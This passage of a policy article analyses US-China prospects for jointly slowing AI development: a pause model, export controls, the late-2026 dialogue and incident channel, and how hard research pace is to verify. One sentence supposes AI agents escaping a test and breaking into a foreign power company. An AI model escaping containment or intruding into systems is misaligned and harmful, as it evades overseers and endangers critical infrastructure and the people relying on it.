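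The two states are in a prisoner's dilemma if the harm from a disaster is below 2.33, and in an assurance game if it is above. Human extinction would easily exceed that threshold. But the probability of disaster matters just as much. If leaders put it at 5% instead of 15%, the threshold rises to 9.

Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls to argue that fear of losing control is growing, but the people who would decide on a moratorium may not share that fear. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump as calling the technology "almost completely good" and opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The study is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model also assumes that a pause removes all the danger. The model shows that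 racing isn't always in a state's interest, but not whether the United States and China are in the trust outcome or a worse one.

### Can pacing and export controls go together?

In November, Amodei again proposed that the United States pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". The two policies support each other as long as the United States is slowing down alone. If the controls slow Chinese developers to three-quarters speed, they double the time that American developers can gain by working at half speed.

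They may conflict once the two governments negotiate. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause becomes harder to reach as the winner's advantage grows. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which suggests to Chinese leaders that losing would be very bad for them. Controls could also leave China so far behind that it gives up on overtaking, but they might instead push it into the subversion outcome, where it races while the Americans hold back.

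The terms of an agreement would also be a problem. If both countries promised to advance at half speed, the United States would stay ahead and China would have agreed to remain second. If both promised to stop at the same level of capability, China could catch up and the American lead would disappear. Amodei says that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, so he seems to need the first kind of agreement, but China has good reason to insist on the second or to demand more chips in return for accepting the first.

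Strong countries can sometimes impose a common standard on others, as the United States and Britain did when they pressed Japan to accept the Basel rules on bank capital. That pressure worked because Japanese banks needed access to markets in New York and London. The United States has already denied China the best American chips, so it would have to restore some access before it could threaten to withdraw it.

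So far the controls haven't stopped the two governments from talking. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Three days later, President Xi told President Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But neither country has yet had to slow its AI development, so these talks are only a weak test of whether Amodei's combination could produce a joint slowdown.

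### The talks in late 2026

In September the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They could not agree on a name for the subject, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House text that uses "Super Intelligence" and a Chinese one that uses "AI".

The channel would be useful if an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, which officials in Beijing might take for an attack. But by mid-November the governments had not said what counted as an incident or who would answer a call, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

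Bessent expected the United States and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian expected more, including a shared scale for grading risks, deadlines for reporting incidents, and consequences for failing to report them.

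Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced this on television, and no written statement mentions it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Officials scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November (United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026).

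None of the agreements announced by the end of the Shenzhen summit limits the pace of AI development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Abiri suggests discussing a more modest topic next, what developers should have to do before they release a system.

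Domestic rules could help governments warn each other about AI accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. California already requires such reports, but the federal government would need something like the FRONTIER Act to require them nationwide.

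### Why research is harder to check than missiles

Arms control works best with large objects that take a long time to build. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each deploy up to 700 missiles and heavy bombers. Each country could watch the other's missile silos and air bases by satellite and send inspectors up to 18 times a year. AI chips are smaller, but only a few factories make the most advanced ones, and a big data centre needs about as much electricity as a city.

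The pace of research is much harder to observe, because the same chips can serve customers or run experiments. Suppose a company secretly runs experiments on 5% of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre. At the chip speed assumed earlier, those 5,000 chips would complete about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, more than half of California's threshold for a frontier model. The company could divide those operations among hundreds of small experiments, none of which would look like a frontier training run.

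Developers also make progress by finding better methods. A new training method might fit on a few pages, and an inspector who counted every chip in the country would miss it. To measure the pace of progress directly, the inspector would have to test a company's best models at least twice and be sure that the company had not hidden a better one.

Such an inspector would learn a lot that rival developers could use. Anthropic does not show its models' architecture even to METR, whose evaluators it invited, so it would be very unlikely to show it to Chinese officials. A Chinese laboratory would be just as reluctant to admit American inspectors.

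Biological weapons are a discouraging precedent. The 1972 convention bans them but provides for no routine inspections, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme for almost two decades.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants the United States to use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. Counting chips is probably the most practical start, since it can at least show whether a country could carry out very large training runs. Export controls would make even counting chips harder, because a company that has smuggled them in has a strong reason to hide them. The Chinese government would also have little reason to help American inspectors find smuggled chips unless it could declare them without losing them.
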